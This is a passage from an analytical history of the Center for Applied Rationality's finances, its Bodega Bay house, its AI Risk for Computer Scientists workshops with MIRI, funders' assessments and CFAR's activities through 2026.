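CFAR exceeded its target. In February 2018, Michaud announced in CFAR's *Fundraising and Leadership Updates* that individual donors had given $768,000, nearly twice what the appeal implied they had given the year before. He called it CFAR's most successful fundraiser yet. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit, gave $800,000 for the down payment on the house. Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1 million over two years, an average of $500,000 a year, compared with the $400,000 a year CFAR had budgeted for.

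CFAR therefore had all the money Michaud had asked for, but it got the house late. He had hoped to move in near the beginning of the year, and now expected the house to be ready for workshops around the beginning of June or July. The forecast for 2018 had assumed a full year there, but CFAR would have at most about seven months. In the post that gave the new date, Michaud also announced that he was stepping down as executive director. His successor was Timothy Telleen-Lawton, a CFAR instructor and former manager at the charity evaluator GiveWell.

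The purchase went roughly as planned. CFAR recorded the property at $1,734,000 and owed about $926,000 on it at the end of 2018. BERI's $800,000 covers nearly all of the difference. According to CFAR's audited accounts, the mortgage payment was $5,503 a month, which left room for maintenance within Michaud's estimate of $6,000 to $10,000. In an informal summary of its finances, CFAR (2019) said it spent about $2.6 million in 2018, around 40% of it on buying and renovating the house. That is a little over $1 million, so renovation and other costs probably added more than $200,000 to the down payment.

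The audited accounts also show that spending on venues and lodging fell from $565,477 in 2017 to $301,339 in 2018. This reduction of about $264,000 was more than half the yearly saving Michaud had forecast, though CFAR had the house for only about half of 2018. But CFAR now had to pay for maintenance and interest, and some of the reduction may have come from running different programs. Program income also fell, from $306,313 to $140,171. Michaud had planned for lower fees because most of the new programs were to be free, but the loss of about $166,000 offset much of the saving on venues.

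The house made long programs much cheaper to host. CFAR's *August Newsletter* describes a 14-day summer fellowship there in 2019. At the 2017 average of about $4,100 a day, renting a venue for that long would have cost around $57,000, more than ten months of mortgage payments.

The overall budget was less accurate. Michaud had budgeted $1.2 million, which he described as a reduction of about 30% from the previous year. CFAR spent roughly $1.56 million in 2018, excluding the house purchase and renovation. The overrun came from programs and other operating expenses, which were about $900,000 rather than the $510,000 he had budgeted. Salaries were about a quarter of the $2.6 million total, or some $650,000, which was almost what he had forecast. (The tax return gives $828,638 for pay and benefits, but that includes LessWrong and other projects that were legally part of CFAR but not managed by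 it.)

Months of renting while CFAR waited for the house explain part of the overrun, but spending stayed high afterward. In the first ten months of 2019, when it already owned the building, CFAR spent about $1.4 million, a rate of nearly $1.7 million a year. It expected to spend around $115,000 a month in 2020, or $1.38 million in total. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, which also covers the housed projects, shows a deficit of $604,681 and only $162,738 in program income for 2019. The house had made workshops cheaper to hold, but CFAR still needed well over $1 million a year from donors and grantmakers.

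## The AIRCS workshops and the judgments of outside funders

CFAR's main new program after the appeal was a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which it began holding with MIRI in February 2018. The schedule Michaud had shown donors did not include them. The four-day workshops were free for participants, and CFAR and MIRI ran about nine a year, partly to introduce people with strong technical skills to the alignment problem and partly to help MIRI recruit.

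### How the workshops worked

Most participants were programmers, though the organizers also accepted mathematicians, physicists and others with similar skills. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* page, they drew heavily on communities whose thinking seemed suited to the problem, such as functional programmers, who build programs from mathematical functions. The organizers paid for travel from anywhere in the world and hosted the workshops at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay. Each workshop had about 15 people, compared with 23 at a mainline workshop, to leave more time for one-on-one conversation.

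About half the curriculum was rationality training, and the rest dealt with AI. Participants discussed how to forecast AI progress, where different researchers thought the technical problems lay, and what research might help. In one session, the speaker made an argument based on comparing the computing power of existing machines with that of brains, then asked the group what was wrong with it. There was also circling, a group exercise in which people try to describe what they are feeling and thinking at that moment.

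CFAR's 2016 program for machine learning researchers consisted of most of a standard workshop followed by a day of AI discussion. The AIRCS workshops spent much more time on AI, and the organizers later increased the share of material on AI risk and on the biases that seem to arise when people discuss it.

### Hires and career changes

In a December 2019 progress report, CFAR (2019) said AIRCS had taken about a third of its staff time since 2018. Twelve graduates had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR believed the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine cases. MIRI had hired six graduates and was considering more. Others had joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the research nonprofit Ought and OpenAI's alignment team. Three of the twelve had since left their positions, two of them internships, and no longer worked as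 alignment researchers.

At nine workshops a year with 15 people each, AIRCS would have had roughly 250 participants by then, so about one in 20 had gone into technical safety work. More may have followed, since CFAR's earlier programs had often taken a couple of years to show effects. But the workshops could have played a "non-trivial" role even for someone who would have taken the same job a few months later, and CFAR acknowledged that neither its staff nor the participants were good at predicting what would have happened otherwise.

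CFAR did not give a cost for AIRCS. A third of its 2018 salaries would be a little over $200,000 a year, before adding travel, food and MIRI staff time.

The progress report also covered 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of the 66, 38 had attended some kind of workshop, and CFAR thought workshops had played a non-trivial part in the careers of at least 15. The attendance figure mainly shows how closely CFAR was connected to a small field, because a researcher could attend a workshop after choosing the work. The 15 cases are more relevant, but they depend on the same sort of judgment as the nine AIRCS cases.

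CFAR acknowledged that MIRI had benefited disproportionately, and it advised donors who had a low opinion of MIRI's research to lower their estimate of CFAR accordingly. When it applied for a grant in 2019, it listed 24 graduates of its programs who had later decided to work on AI safety, 16 of whom were at MIRI. It guessed that career changes accounted for only about half of its impact, and that the rest came from things like better reasoning about existential risk and useful friendships, for which it had less evidence.

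### 2018 and 2019 compared with the plan

Michaud's schedule for 2018 included seven strategy workshops for people who wanted to work on AI safety outside technical research. CFAR's progress report mentions none, and AIRCS recruited people for technical research instead. The summer fellowship continued, and together with AIRCS it made up about half of CFAR's workshop output over the two years. CFAR therefore moved toward AI as it had promised, but with a different kind of participant than it had planned.

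CFAR also ran more programs in Europe, where 23% of its workshop days took place. These programs included three mainline workshops in the Czech Republic, a training program for mentors and a workshop at FHI. Local effective altruists handled much of the logistics in the Czech Republic, as they had in 2017. The house in California could not save CFAR any rent on the European programs. In 2019 ESPR, the European summer program for high school students, became an independent organization.

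Michaud had forecast a third more programs for newcomers in 2018, but CFAR reported that its total number of workshop-days, including workshops it ran with others, had stayed roughly constant for three years. CFAR could still have run more programs if they were shorter. But AIRCS groups were about a third smaller than mainline ones, so the same number of days probably reached fewer new people.

Michaud's own formula gives a rough idea of the shortfall. If special programs rose from 20% of the total to 50%, and each was worth 3.3 mainline workshops, the average program would be worth 2.15 instead of 1.46. With no growth in volume, impact would be about 1.5 times the earlier level, compared with the 2.75 he had forecast. Allowing for the smaller AIRCS groups lowers this to about 1.2. (These figures use a ratio from CFAR's older AI programs, which may not apply to AIRCS.)

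The appeal had treated money and a venue as the main limits on what CFAR could do. CFAR got both, but its workshop-days did not increase. The number of staff seems to have been a tighter limit. By the end of 2019 CFAR had considerably fewer staff than in 2017 or 2018, and they typically spent about a third of their workdays at workshops, where they worked nearly all their waking hours. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left since CFAR began, five said burnout was a substantial reason. One former employee thought that a shortage of operations staff had little to do with it. CFAR was considering three-month sprints with a month's break between them, and believed it could fairly easily run more workshops if it had more staff.

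### A workshop that was also a job interview

AIRCS's second purpose was to find recruits for MIRI, and this caused trouble for at least one participant, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory who applied to MIRI in 2019. After an online quiz and two interviews, MIRI asked the applicant to do a paid two-day programming task and to attend an AIRCS workshop so it could meet them before deciding on an internship.

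The applicant later described how hard it was to take part fully. The circling exercise seemed to call for honesty about one's feelings in front of people who might influence the hiring decision. For the rationality classes, participants chose a real problem to work on, and the applicant's most pressing problem was needing a job. Staff asked for feedback on the workshop before the applicant knew the outcome, and MIRI turned the applicant down half a week after the workshop ended.

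The AI sessions also left the applicant unsure what anyone could concretely do about alignment, or why the staff thought the danger was so great. The applicant was still glad to have gone, and praised the staff for taking care that the subject did not overwhelm people.

The MIRI recruiter confirmed that the workshop had decided the outcome. He had thought beforehand that the applicant was a smart programmer who probably knew too little about AI safety to join immediately, and the workshop showed that he was right. He agreed that the situation was awkward, believed he had warned the applicant about it, and thought the account misinterpreted some of what people had said. Salamon replied that AIRCS was not only a recruiting program for MIRI, and that its organizers hoped people would go on to various careers in AI safety. She wrote that they were slowly making small changes in response to feedback.

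This is one person's experience, and another commenter thought most people at such events were less troubled by the overlap. But the experience also shows why AIRCS hires are difficult to interpret. Some participants were already well into MIRI's hiring process when they arrived. If MIRI hired one of them afterward, the workshop might have persuaded the person to take the job or only helped MIRI choose. Helping MIRI choose well is also valuable, and CFAR listed MIRI's greater familiarity with candidates among the benefits, but it doesn't bring a new person into the field.

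The last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. As of 2023, MIRI was not planning any more but had not ruled them out.

### What funders thought

Outside donors and grantmakers had to decide how much weight to give CFAR's claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer in the rationality community, gave CFAR $4,000 in December 2017 despite his worries about its impact count.

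A month later, Open Philanthropy decided to renew its support for CFAR with $1 million over two years. Its *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* found that CFAR had "largely met" its milestones for organizational improvement. Open Philanthropy would now judge CFAR primarily on whether it provided "adequate evidence" that its programs led people to more valuable careers. It did not define "adequate", so CFAR had no published threshold to aim for.

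CFAR held no fundraiser in 2018. An alumnus had been accused of causing serious harm, and CFAR believed it had made significant mistakes in handling the case and wanted to investigate them before asking for money. Skipping the fundraiser left it short of funds in early 2019, when it applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund concerned with risks to humanity's future.

The fund recommended $150,000. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the decision in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, was technically a CFAR employee because he worked on LessWrong, which received operational support from CFAR. He felt free to criticize the organization but was slightly hesitant to speak harshly of individuals because he worked in the same building as them.

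Habryka thought CFAR's introductory workshops had done a lot of good in the past. They had recruited people to work on existential risk and made some who already worked on it more effective. He put particular weight on the standards of reasoning they had spread, such as double crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. He believed that many early arguments about AI risk were hard to test by experiment, and that a community able to judge them in other ways was needed.

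He was less sure about the future. He said all of CFAR's founding staff and many other early employees had left, though after talking to Salamon he was no longer sure how much she had stepped back. The remaining staff seemed to him not very interested in the introductory workshops, which he considered one of CFAR's best routes to impact, and CFAR seemed to be struggling to attract talented people. He also thought the current staff cared less than their predecessors about finding the truth and more about personal productivity.

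Habryka liked the AIRCS workshops, which could concentrate on the kind of reasoning he valued, but he expected MIRI to pay for them whatever the fund did. The workshops still needed CFAR to exist and supply instructors. The deciding reason for the grant was that CFAR might otherwise have had to lay off a significant part of its staff. The money was meant to prevent layoffs until the next grant round, by which time he hoped to understand CFAR better.

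The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report listed a second recommendation of $150,000, but the fund withdrew the grant because a private donor had offered to pay it instead. Habryka still found CFAR's long-term plans confusing. He argued that this was partly deliberate, because CFAR avoided organizing its work around simple measures that outsiders could check. He saw some advantage in this, since an organization that depends on a simple measure may start to choose work that looks good to donors, but he thought CFAR had taken it too far.

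He therefore relied on his trust in the people. He had learned a lot from Salamon about long-term planning and had made some of his best decisions at CFAR events. He warned that this evidence probably wouldn't persuade anyone else. His judgment was well informed, but he belonged to the same community and did not offer his judgment as a test of CFAR's figures. He later added that the recommendation was not a firm endorsement of CFAR's long-term plans.

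By the end of 2019 CFAR had about 12 months of funding left, counting grants it expected to receive. Telleen-Lawton (2019), in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*, told donors that uncertainty about CFAR's long-term funding sources made planning difficult. CFAR also wanted to hire someone to help Keys collect data, and it was setting up an outside advisory board to publish reviews of its progress.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a final "exit grant" of $375,000 for CFAR's general support. It described the grant as about a year of operating support, but CFAR had expected to spend $115,000 a month in 2020, and at that rate the money would have lasted just over three months. Open Philanthropy did not say why it was ending its general support, or whether CFAR had met the standard of evidence set in 2018. In 2022 it recommended another $700,000 to CFAR over two years for SPARC, the summer program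 for high school students. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, had given CFAR more than $1.6 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

### CFAR after 2020

CFAR ran far fewer programs after the pandemic began, though it held four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. Salamon had come to doubt much of what CFAR had been doing, and she explained why at the end of 2025 in *What's going on at CFAR?*, an update and fundraising appeal.

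She wrote that most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. She was frightened about AI throughout those years. At workshops she paid most attention to participants who might do good work on AI safety, give money or help spread the community's culture, and she also thought them the most worth inviting back.

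Keys found in 2017 that alumni with an increase in expected impact were more likely to have attended later workshops. If staff preferred to invite back people who already seemed likely to work on AI safety, some of that pattern came from the invitations.

Salamon also regretted that CFAR had tried to change its participants without putting equal effort into listening to them, and that its instructors had claimed more authority than they deserved. Many staff had worked more than 60 hours a week. She no longer wanted CFAR to recruit for AI safety or to promise donors an effect on AI risk, and said she would rather close it than return to the old approach. Duncan Sabien, its former curriculum director, publicly opposed the restart, though most of the people Salamon heard from welcomed it.

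CFAR resumed its introductory workshops in November 2025. About two-thirds of the material came from the old curriculum, and the instructors now worked very part-time. The first workshop lost around $28,400. The house in Bodega Bay, the strongest part of the 2017 appeal, had been a significant net expense since 2020 because CFAR used it less and few other groups booked it. CFAR had about $129,000, enough to last about four months, and hoped to raise between $125,000 and $200,000.

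CFAR later reported on the funding platform Manifund that it had fallen short of its goal but had held another workshop in January 2026. In June, Davis Kingsley and Preston Greene announced in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* that the next one would run from September 30 to October 4 in the San Francisco Bay Area.
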